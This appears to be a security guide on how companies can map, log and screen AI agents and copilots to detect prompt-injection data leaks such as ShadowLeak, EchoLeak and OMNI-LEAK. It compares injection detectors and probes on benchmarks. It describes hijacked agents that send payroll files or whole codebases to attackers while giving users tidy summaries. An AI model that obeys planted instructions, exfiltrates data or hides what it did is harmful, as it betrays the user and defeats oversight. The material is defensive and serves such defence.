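Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), a public warning from 22 September, gives the same dates for the report and the fix. Radware didn't say in its timeline what OpenAI changed.

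Customers therefore largely have to trust that the repair works. They also can't use their own network records to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before August, because the request would never have appeared there. Radware expects the same pattern to work through other sources that users can connect to Deep Research, such as shared drives, calendars and code repositories. A company can add its own safeguard by restricting which of these its staff may connect, or by using OpenAI's later Lockdown Mode, which switches Deep Research off.

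### Monitoring of employees' computers

Security software on a company computer records which programs run, which files they open and where they connect. It raises an alarm when it finds malware or when someone copies a sensitive file to a USB stick. It can record little of what Deep Research or a cloud copilot does, because the search through the user's mailbox runs on the provider's servers and the computer only displays the conversation.

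An agent installed on the computer is easier to observe. Amazon's Kiro, for instance, read local files and wrote their contents into its own settings, and monitoring software could in principle have logged both steps. But they would have been hard to recognise as theft, because the company had approved the program and coding agents routinely open and change files.

According to Hoitingh, Microsoft's software can now discover 60 types of agent on company computers, up from three. On managed Windows computers, its DLP can also monitor and restrict sensitive data sent by FTP and SFTP, two old file-transfer methods that it previously didn't cover. These methods matter because an agent with command-line access can use whatever programs the computer has. Hoitingh advises security chiefs to treat local agents as a new route for exfiltration, and to decide which agents are allowed and which data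 must never leave through a prompt or a tool call.

### Access control

Access control checks whether a person or program has permission to open something. It blocks those without permission and can raise an alarm after repeated attempts. A hijacked copilot usually triggers neither response. Copilot handles each prompt with the permissions of the user who sent it, so a search planted by an attacker looks like the employee's own. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without DLP rules, Copilot and agents process every document the user can access, whatever its classification.

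Many employees can access more than they need. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because someone added a project group to it three years ago. The analyst may never have looked there, but Copilot searches it and summarises the papers when the analyst asks about the latest quarter. A DLP rule for Copilot only stops Copilot from using the content. The analyst still has permission to open the papers and can drag one into a prompt, which DLP doesn't scan.

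Agents that a company builds itself can weaken access control further. Neelakrishnan describes early systems that copied documents into a search index without recording who was allowed to read each one. An employee who couldn't open a personnel document could then ask the agent about it and get a summary. Such an agent may also act under its own account, and the log then records that account instead of the person who made the request.

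Access control rarely detects this kind of leak, but it does limit the damage. An agent can't pass on a document that neither it nor its user may open, whatever instructions an attacker gives it. Removing the analyst's forgotten access would have protected the board papers from Copilot and from anyone who stole the analyst's password. As Bertram explains, a label can also encrypt a file and withhold the right to extract its text, so that people can read it but Copilot can't process it. However, people then can't copy text from the file either.

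### Alarms on unusual volume

Some tools learn how much data a person normally opens or sends and raise an alarm when the amount jumps. Neelakrishnan argues that AI agents undermine this method because they read systematically, in bursts and in large quantities, which would look like theft if a person did it. Security staff can tolerate the false alarms or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold lets a real thief take more data without setting off an alarm. Neelakrishnan, who works in enterprise data security, offers this as professional judgement and gives no measurements.

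A leak can also be too small to reach any sensible alert threshold. The ShadowLeak demonstration took a name and an address, and the SearchLeak demonstration took a single subject line. Slow leaks are hard to detect for the same reason.

Volume alarms can still catch bulk copying, including by an agent that someone has misconfigured or pointed at the wrong folder. They should work better if each agent has its own account and record of normal activity. A purchasing assistant that normally reads forty documents a day would then trigger an alarm if it read four thousand, even if another agent reads that many every hour.

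### The warnings at CISA

Conventional tools do sometimes catch data on its way to an AI service. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive but unclassified material to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The uploads set off several automated security warnings, according to an account of Politico's report by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

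The agency confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS [Department of Homeland Security] controls in place" and that the use was short and limited. The agency's account puts the last use in mid-July 2025, which conflicts with Politico's report of warnings as late as the first week of August. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Grassley (2026) asked whether the allegations were accurate and requested the findings of an internal review.

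If Politico's account is right, the tools worked because the circumstances suited them: a person sent existing documents from a government system to a public website. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, so the destination alone may have been enough to cause a warning. The public accounts don't identify which tool raised the warnings or what it reacted to. The warnings also may not have stopped the documents from leaving. In his letter, Grassley asks whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them.

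The case is therefore evidence against the broadest claims about older tools, but not much evidence about agents. An employee who uploads a contract to a chatbot leaves much the same traces as one who uploads it to a file-sharing site, whereas in ShadowLeak the user uploaded nothing.

### Which claims rest on independent evidence

Much of the case against conventional tools comes from companies that sell alternatives. Freestone, the chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, writes that to every traditional security tool "nothing is wrong", and he recommends controls of the kind Kiteworks provides. Journalists can repeat such claims without testing them. In TechRadar's report on ShadowLeak, the claim that such attacks often evade traditional security products came from Radware's director of threat intelligence.

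Freestone also cites research that doesn't support the point. The benchmark figures in the article measure how often models obey hostile text, not how often a gateway or DLP product misses the resulting leak. Freestone opens by stating that Google and another company have reported attacks on AI systems in use that led to data exfiltration. If this refers to Google's scan of the public web, it goes well beyond the findings, since Google documented no theft. Tenable supports its claim with examples and reasoning, but reports no tests of the tools it wants customers to move beyond.

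The evidence on DLP in Copilot is better. Microsoft states in its own documentation that DLP doesn't scan uploaded files, and a company has little reason to invent limits for a product it sells. Microsoft also states that Copilot works with the user's permissions. The evidence for leaks through trusted services comes from two working attacks. Security firms found those too, but Microsoft confirmed that the flaws were real by acknowledging and fixing them.

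Customers can check Radware's claim about leaks from a provider's servers by asking each vendor where its agent's web requests start and whether customers can see a record of them. If the requests start on the vendor's servers and customers get no record, a better gateway won't help with these leaks.

The argument about volume alarms has the weakest support, since it rests on one practitioner's experience. A company considering replacing its alarms could run the old and new ones on the same month of agent activity, with some staged leaks added, and compare what each flags.

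## Mapping what an agent can reach and recording what it does

To notice that an agent did something its user never asked for, a defender has to know what the agent did and what the user wanted. Before any attack, the company has to find out which agents it has and what each can reach, then keep a record detailed enough to reconstruct any one task.

### Finding the agents

Much of the guidance on agents comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes security advice. Keren Katz, who co-leads its list of risks for agents, said in *OWASP GenAI Security Project Releases Top 10 Risks and Mitigations* (2025) that companies often come under attack "without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Katz also works for the vendor Tenable, but the claim is plausible because an employee can connect a chatbot to a work mailbox in a few minutes.

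Web gateways and the monitoring software on company computers will find some of these agents. Mail and file systems usually keep a list of outside applications that employees have allowed to read their data, which helps find agents running in a provider's cloud. In *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, the security vendor Koi recommends recording each component's source, version, requested permissions and last review date.

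The inventory should also cover skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with ChatGPT's discontinued plugins, which could do only what their published descriptions listed. A skill's author doesn't have to declare what the skill needs, and nothing in the standard enforces a declaration. The user approves the skill once, and it keeps its permissions. Someone at the company therefore has to read the instructions and scripts, and reread them after each update.

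Criminals already use this route. Li and colleagues cite a campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 and collected login keys and tokens from developers' machines. Unlike the demonstrations against Copilot, this was real theft, but it came through add-ons that people had installed rather than text that an agent read.

### The mail assistant's access table

For each agent, the company records what private data the agent can read, who can supply text that it reads and how it could send data out. These are Willison's three conditions. The last is the easiest to record incompletely. The research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, whose entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers documents, customer records and generated images as well as emails. According to PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS, attackers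 also examine an agent's tools to find data sources and ways to send data out.

Suppose the manufacturer has since connected its mail assistant to a scheduling agent as well.

| Feature | Private data within reach | Who can put text there | How data could leave | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Correspondence, prices, login codes | Anyone who knows the address | – | Keep and monitor |
| Document search | Every file the manager may open | Staff, and suppliers whose files staff saved | – | Limit to purchasing folders |
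| Sending mail | – | – | Message text, attachments, choice of recipient | Keep and monitor |
| Fetching links | – | Whoever runs the page | The address requested | Limit to shipping sites in use, and monitor |
| Answers on screen | – | – | Images that load by themselves, links the manager clicks | Remove images and outside links |
| Link previews | – | – | The address that mail or chat software requests to build the preview | Switch off |
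| Scheduling agent | Colleagues' calendars | Anyone who can send an invitation | Invitations to outside guests | Disconnect |

The danger comes from combinations of rows. The combination of the inbox, document search and sending mail deserves monitoring first, because any stranger can write to the inbox, the search reaches the most valuable files, and one email is enough to send a whole file to any address. The company can't remove this combination without giving up what the manager wanted the assistant for.

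Fetching links comes next. A web address carries less data than an attachment, but the request leaves nothing in the manager's Sent folder, so a log of requests may be the only trace. Limiting the assistant to a few shipping sites helps if none of them fetches other addresses on request, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

The other routes are of little use for answering suppliers, so the company can remove them. Link previews are one route that is easy to overlook. Many mail and chat programs automatically request a linked page to show its title and picture, so any data in the link's address leaves before anyone clicks. Once the company has switched previews off and tested that they stay off, nobody has to monitor that route.

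*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the table should include connected agents, even ones that look harmless, like the scheduling agent. In its experiment, a coordinating agent passed work to a database agent and an email agent. The database agent could read a private table of employee records only when a user with permission was asking, so the researchers planted text in a public table. When a user with permission asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the planted text and retrieved employees' social security numbers, and the email agent sent them to the attacker.

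At least one version of this attack worked on four of the five models tested. Newer models may resist it better, but the finding matters for the inventory whatever the success rate. The database agent couldn't send mail and the email agent couldn't read the database, so a company that assessed them separately might have judged both safe. If the manufacturer keeps the scheduling agent, it has to treat everything that agent can read or send as within the mail assistant's reach.

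### What an investigator needs in the record

The record should tie the following together under one task number, with times:

- The user's request, in full. Without it, nobody can judge whether a search or an email was part of the job.
- Each retrieved item with its provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have written it. The company should keep the text the model received as well as the link, because a website can change a page or show an agent different text from what a person sees.
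- Every tool call with its full arguments. An entry that an email went out is of little use without the recipient, the text and the attachments.
- Every outgoing request with its complete address, including requests for images. In EchoLeak the domain looked harmless, and the secret was in the rest of the address.
- The identity used, which means both the account whose permissions applied and the person who started the task, since the account may be the agent's own.
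- The model's version, with the operator's instructions and tool descriptions in force at the time. A planted email may work on one version and fail on the next, so an investigator who reruns the task on a newer model could wrongly clear the email.
- Changes to the agent's memory, with the item that led to each. An instruction saved in March could cause a leak in June, when the original email is no longer in the context.

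A log that records only tool names can miss a leak. On two mornings, the manager asks the mail assistant to summarise the unread mail and answer anything routine. Both times the assistant reads mail, searches documents and sends a message, so the logged tool names are the same. On the first morning it searches for a supplier's order number and sends that supplier a delivery date. On the second it searches for the payroll file and sends it to an address that appears only in a stranger's email. The arguments show that the payroll file was leaked, and the provenance shows which email caused it.

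For an agent that runs in a provider's cloud, as in ShadowLeak, the record will lack the outgoing requests unless the provider supplies them.

### How current guidance compares

MITRE's logging advice is close to this list. As PromptRiskDB reproduces it, a company should log a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. Installation commands are a useful addition because they show when a skill was installed. PromptRiskDB's summary doesn't mention where retrieved text came from or changes to memory.

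OWASP's main document on agents lists risks, so it is less specific about what to log. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) puts agent goal hijacking first and gives EchoLeak as the example. It has separate entries for tool misuse, identity abuse and memory poisoning, which supports recording all three. Graylog's *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* lists recommended measures, including logging agents' activity continuously, tracking their goals and tool use, and raising an alert when either deviates from the norm. Palo Alto Networks, which like Graylog sells security products, adds a continuous inventory of AI components in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*.

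OWASP also keeps a separate list for applications built on language models. For the edition announced in September 2026, OWASP (2026) tested experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, is now third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition. This is a reason to remove unnecessary routes before paying anyone to monitor them.

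At the same time, OWASP took over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which could make records easier to collect. The standard defines hooks, or points in an agent's software where a company can attach its own controls. If vendors adopt it, the manufacturer could apply the same rules to agents from different suppliers.

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents, and OWASP maps its language-model list to NIST's guidance. The mapping helps companies that already organise their security around NIST's frameworks, but it doesn't specify which fields an agent's log should contain.

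OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data, does define individual fields. Its *Gen AI* lists the agent's identifier and version, the model, the documents retrieved, and the arguments and result of each tool call. The recommended minimum for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, so a log can meet it without showing who wrote the document. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. The manufacturer would have to add fields for authorship, authorisation and changes to memory. It should also expect the format to change, since TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes it as still in development.

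### When the log becomes a store of secrets

A log with all these fields contains the manager's mail, the order sheet and any password that appeared in either. An intruder who gained access to the log could read all of this without tricking the assistant. The log also contains things employees may not expect their employer to read, such as a question to the assistant about medical leave.

OpenTelemetry therefore leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and tool arguments and results are optional too. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cites storage cost, regulation and the need to control access to users' data separately. The default protects privacy, but the two mornings would look identical in the manufacturer's log.

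For systems in daily use, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store, with only references to it in the main log. Analysts can then do routine work with times, tool names and destinations, and open the text only after an alarm. The company should restrict the text store to a few named people and log each time they open it. It can also replace each known password or key with a fingerprint, a code computed from that password or key and a separate secret key. If the same password appears unchanged in a later request, the fingerprints match, so analysts can recognize it without seeing it. Names, prices and other ordinary text are harder to remove because they may be the evidence of the leak.

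Storage cost is manageable for a company of this size. Suppose 200 employees each give the assistant 20 tasks a day, and each task brings in 200 kilobytes of text, roughly a hundred pages. That makes 0.8 gigabytes a day. But the harness typically sends the model the whole context again at every step, so a log that stores each step in full could hold ten copies of the same email. Storing each item once and referring to it by number avoids this duplication.

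Deleting the text after a few months limits cost and the damage from a break-in, but it may destroy the early evidence of a slow leak. How long to keep the text is also a legal question. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the files Copilot consulted, because they might be relevant to the case.

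### Logs that miss the event

Even a company that logs its agents' activity may find no record of a leak. Mitiga's *007* describes a demonstration from early 2026 in which the security company's researchers wrote a skill for the coding tool Cursor. The skill mixed sound advice on writing software tests with instructions to work quietly and send the project elsewhere. A user had to install the skill and ask the agent to use it. After four interactions, the agent had written the tests, copied the entire codebase to a public repository under the attacker's control and given the user a tidy summary. Cursor's skill-audit.log file was empty after two runs.

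Mitiga doesn't explain what that file normally records, so it is unclear whether Cursor failed to log something it should have. The theft did leave a trace on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the stolen code appeared under the agent's name. The developer's computer must also have connected to GitHub to upload it, but developers connect to GitHub all day, so a network log would have helped only if it included the name of the repository.

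Mitiga's *PromptLogger* describes six instruction files in public repositories that sent out prompts, responses and login tokens, and the audit log was often empty. Datadog's *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) reports that some commands in a Claude Code skill run before the model sees the skill, so a log that begins with the model's tool calls could miss them. The company therefore needs a second record, made outside the agent by a gateway or by monitoring software on the computer.

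Large vendors' logs have gaps too. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* disclosed in August 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing that Copilot had opened it. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. Other gaps are deliberate. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says Microsoft's main audit log omits the text of Copilot prompts, which investigators have to get through a separate legal-search tool. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* says customers also have to switch on logging individually for several of the company's AI services.

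A log can miss events even when it is switched on. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such gaps in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, the researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and found that four kinds of change weren't logged, although Microsoft had said in its documentation that they would be. One was switching off the agent's detailed logging, including its record of conversations. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October, but in November two of the changes were again not being logged. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

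The manufacturer can run the same kind of check on its mail assistant. An administrator gives it a task with known steps, waits a day and compares the log with what happened, then repeats this after every update. Between checks, the company can compare the assistant's log with the gateway's or the mail server's. If the mail server shows a message from the assistant but the assistant's log has no matching call, someone should find out why.

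## Screening what the agent reads for planted instructions

A screen checks the text an agent is about to read, while a log helps an investigator after the agent has acted. In the manufacturer's mail assistant, the harness would screen each of the fourteen emails, the order sheet and the shipping page before the model acted on them. If the screen flags an item, the harness can drop it, stop and ask the manager, or send it to a slower, more careful check. The screens that use the least compute examine only the text. Others also need the user's request or access to the model's inner workings.

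### Matching known phrases

The simplest screen checks for phrases that attackers have used before, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. It needs only the text, takes almost no time, and lets an analyst easily see why something was flagged. It misses attacks that use new wording, like the EchoLeak email, and it flags articles that quote attacks, as Google found when it scanned the web.

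A phrase list is still worth keeping as a baseline for comparing detectors, because some trained detectors are no better. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on instructions planted in legal contracts. None was usable, and none clearly beat a simple phrase list. Some flagged nearly every contract, and others flagged almost none. The detectors were largely reacting to the contract rather than to the instruction, since a contract's score with a planted instruction depended heavily on its score without one.

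Software can also learn which words matter instead of using a fixed list. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a word-based classifier on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks while reading data that may contain planted instructions. They then tested it on applications it had not been trained on. It caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, but 38% when it kept the threshold from the training applications. A company that installs a screen with the supplier's default threshold could see a similar drop.

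### Small trained classifiers

Most available screens are small language models trained on examples labelled as attacks or harmless text. The model reads a passage and scores it between 0 and 1, and the harness flags anything above a threshold. Companies can download Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes, and run it themselves. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is proprietary, so customers can't inspect it.

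Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of these detectors on three public tests: AgentDojo, τ-bench (which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline) and BIPIA (which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code). Each detection rate below is measured at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of the harmless items in the same test. The last column shows how many harmless AgentDojo outputs each detector flagged at its default threshold.

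| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | False positives at default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

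PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught those sentences inside tool outputs no more often than sentences it had never seen. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests, and an audit found no overlap between them and its training data. But its makers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, which look like the text an agent reads. A buyer should ask what kind of text a detector was trained on before considering its score.

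False positive rates carried over better from one agent test to the other, and a company can measure them using only its own agent's harmless traffic. The detection rates are optimistic because Liu used fixed, public attacks, and Liu expects attackers who adapt to a detector to do better. The comparison also leaves out closed commercial services such as Prompt Shields.

These classifiers are fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) timed several general safety classifiers, most of them far larger than Prompt Guard 2. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 took a median of about 20 milliseconds per check and caught 68% of English prompt injections. An eight-billion-parameter Nvidia model took 243 milliseconds and caught 85%. Checking the manager's fourteen emails one after another would take between 0.3 and 3.4 seconds. The classifier needs only the text, but if it runs as an outside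 service, the company is sending that service its private mail.

### Why harmless text sets off alarms

A classifier that has learned the wording of attacks can also flag articles that quote them, just as a phrase list does. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several safety models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. One model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Another, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so training can prevent at least this kind of mistake.

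The detector in LLM Guard, a security toolkit, did poorly when tested with a harder set of harmless prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that it caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate and only 0.3% of them at 5%, because harmless prompts with attack-like language scored as high as real attacks. A company whose security team gets newsletters about prompt injection would face the same problem.

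The format of a text can also cause false alarms. In AgentDojo, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a tool's confirmation that a password had been updated. Liu found that removing field names from tool outputs cut PIGuard's false positives from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its detection rate at the default threshold. Even with the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

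An agent reads several items per task, so false alarms add up. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, but nearly 60% of harmless tasks contained at least one flagged output and would have been blocked.

Business email is also hard to screen because so much of it consists of requests. "Please send me the delivery date" is an instruction the mail assistant is supposed to answer, but the same words would be suspicious if the manager had only asked for a summary. A classifier that isn't given the manager's request can't distinguish the two cases.

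### A second model as judge

A judge is a general language model that receives the user's request and the new text, and checks whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The company needs access to the conversation and to any capable model, which it can rent.

Liu tried two small open models as judges. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 57% and 55% of the attacks on AgentDojo, and 54% and 78% on τ-bench. The best classifiers did better on both benchmarks. The judges' results also depended on how the question was worded. When Liu asked about actions, one judge caught just 1% of the BIPIA attacks that alter the assistant's answer to the user. In the mail assistant, that judge would miss an email that falsifies the manager's summary.

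Larger judges have had disappointingly high false positive rates. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested many models on web pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate among the most advanced ones, at 3.8% to 4.8%. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was between 84 and 87 out of 100. A specialised detector with only 0.8 billion parameters scored 98 on the pages' original HTML.

A separate check for planted instructions can help even if it uses the same model as the agent. *BrowseSafe++* found that when a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged that instruction in a separate test 74% of the time.

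The judge's main drawback is that it is slow. Judges take about a second per item, as Kale and Vishwanath note, so developers often run a faster screen first and send only flagged items to the judge. The judge is also a language model reading an attacker's text, and Liu didn't test how well it resists attacks designed to fool it.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft researchers, marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. It doesn't look for attacks. According to the summary in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the harness can put markers around the text, insert a mark throughout it, or encode it. Spotlighting adds some text to the context but needs no second model. The manufacturer could use spotlighting in an agent it built, but not in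 a copilot whose harness belongs to the vendor.

Spotlighting raises no alarms, so it is judged by how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes its work, not by detection and false positive rates. Dong and colleagues tested a simpler related defence, a safety reminder attached to every tool result, on difficult AgentDojo attacks. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and from 47.2% to 18.2% on the smaller Qwen3-8B. On the smallest model tested, the rate rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.5%. Ye and colleagues found that a label is only one of the cues a model uses to recognise the source of text, which may explain some of this variation.

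When a model ignores a marked attack, the company does not learn that anyone tried. A company that wants to know whether it is being targeted also needs a detector.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these hidden states. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it examines the model's internal response to the text rather than the text itself.

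Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version, TaskTracker, in *Get my drift?*. They recorded a model's hidden states after it read the user's request, and again after it also read an outside document. The difference between the two recordings tended to show when the document contained another task. They trained the probe on questions paired with encyclopedia paragraphs, some with an extra task inserted, but no real attacks. On new material that included attacks, the probe scored above 0.99 for six models.

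That score is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. TaskTracker also beat Prompt Shields and the first Prompt Guard, but the setting was much simpler than an agent's work, in which planted text can arrive at any point in a long series of tool calls.

In August 2026, Dong and colleagues tested eight open models as agents on AgentDojo, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They combined AgentDojo's four applications with four sets of standing instructions and six styles of attack, which gave 92 usable settings and about 60,000 runs for most of the models.

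In each run, they recorded the hidden state at every layer each time the model was about to produce the first token of a response. They labelled each of these points positive if the latest tool result contained planted text, whether or not the model went on to obey it.

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum, z = w·h + b, into a probability. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers trained one probe per layer on 8 of the 92 settings. The hardest test used 16 settings in which the application, the standing instructions and the attack style were all new to the probe.

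The best layer's probe scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on this test, depending on the model. The researchers chose that layer by its test score, which slightly inflates the results. The probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks. It stayed above 0.99 when another model repeatedly rewrote the attacks until they fooled the agent, though the rewriting was not designed to fool the probe.

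But an AUROC is not a detection rate, and a probe can get a high one for the wrong reason. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already warned of this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, after studying a single agent that reads screenshots. In October, Kale and Vishwanath retested the method of Dong and colleagues on six open models. They built a rival detector from seven numbers, such as how many messages had passed and how long the latest tool output was. It used no information about the model or the meaning of the text, yet it scored between 0.91 and 0.98. AgentDojo's planted text turns up at predictable moments and makes tool outputs longer, so a detector can score well by using those patterns. Testing in new settings doesn't reveal this shortcut if the same patterns are present there.

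Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the planted text. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins in familiar applications. They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The probes had learned something about attacks, since they still ranked an attack above its twin with an AUROC of 0.87. But they would have sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each.

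The researchers eliminated many of the false alarms by adding two kinds of examples of what not to flag to the training data: the clean twins, and harmless notices in the same format as the attacks. False alarms fell to 17% on clean twins and 33% on harmless instructions. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, the new probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In unfamiliar applications they caught 82%, about the same as the old probes.

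The harm from these false alarms depends on what the system does in response. Dong and colleagues used their alarm to insert a short reminder about injected instructions into the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, this cut successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before. When they inserted the reminder at every step, it completed far fewer. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a reminder, but it could lose an order if it causes the system to drop a supplier's email.

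A probe adds little computing time because the model produces the hidden states anyway. But the probe needs access to those states, which a company has only for open models it runs itself. For a closed model, the vendor has to build the probe. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other models through Qwen3-8B, and a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on the original models. If a company can get a closed agent's full transcript, it may therefore be able to screen it with a probe on a small open model.

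Anthropic already runs probes on tool results in many of its products before the model acts, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Probes help less in some settings. When Claude Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, they reduced the success rate of attack attempts only from 7.1% to 5.1%.

### Text that never reaches the screen

Any of these methods can miss an attack if it never receives the relevant text. Several classifiers in Liu's comparison read only the first 512 tokens, roughly a page. Prompt Guard 2 avoids this by splitting long text into pieces, scoring each one, and using the highest score. A company whose screen has a length limit should check what happens to a ten-page attachment.

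Detection also depends on the format of the text. *BrowseSafe++* tested detectors on different versions of the same web pages, all containing the complete planted instruction. Detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when the page was in Markdown, a simplified text format. A text classifier also can't detect instructions inside a picture, which matters for agents that work from screenshots.

A screen will also miss planted text if it is in the wrong place. It has to check the same copy that the model receives. In the demonstration against Claude, the site showed its planted text only to that agent, so scanning the site separately would have missed it. Alibaba Cloud's text arrived in the output of failed commands from an official tool, so a screen covering only emails and web pages would not have caught it. An instruction saved in the agent's memory can return weeks later without passing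 through the inbox again.

### Whether catching 99% is enough

Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security. An attacker looks for attempts that get past the filter and needs only one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

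Real attempts aren't independent, as figures Anthropic published in September 2026 show. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Probes cut the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%. If that 2.05% rate had applied equally in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in nearly all of them. It succeeded in only 18 of the 40, so its successes were concentrated in particular scenarios. This is better than the simple calculation suggests, but a company would be unlikely to accept a defence that a persistent attacker beats in almost half of cases.

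The usual reply is that nobody should rely on a screen alone. The Google researchers Willison was discussing recommend combining automated attack testing, monitoring, heuristic defences and standard security engineering. Anthropic pairs its probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. In its July tests of Claude Opus 5 in a browser, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards, and no attack succeeded with both layers on. The comparison doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

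A screen also means that an attacker has to write more versions of an attack, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is true if the attempts reach the same organisation and someone reviews what the screen flags. It helps less against an attacker who sends one email to a thousand companies, because each company sees only one attempt. Attackers can also practise against a downloadable classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 without alerting its users.

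Willison accepts that no single defence will solve the problem but doubts that heuristic ones are enough to deploy such systems responsibly. His objection seems right for an agent that can reach valuable files and send mail to any address, so the manufacturer shouldn't widen its mail assistant's access just because it has bought a good screen. A screen is still worth running, since it stops unsophisticated attacks and its alarms can reveal that someone is attempting one.

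### How Google updates Workspace's defences

A screen also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google tries to keep up with these changes in Gmail, Docs and its other office products.

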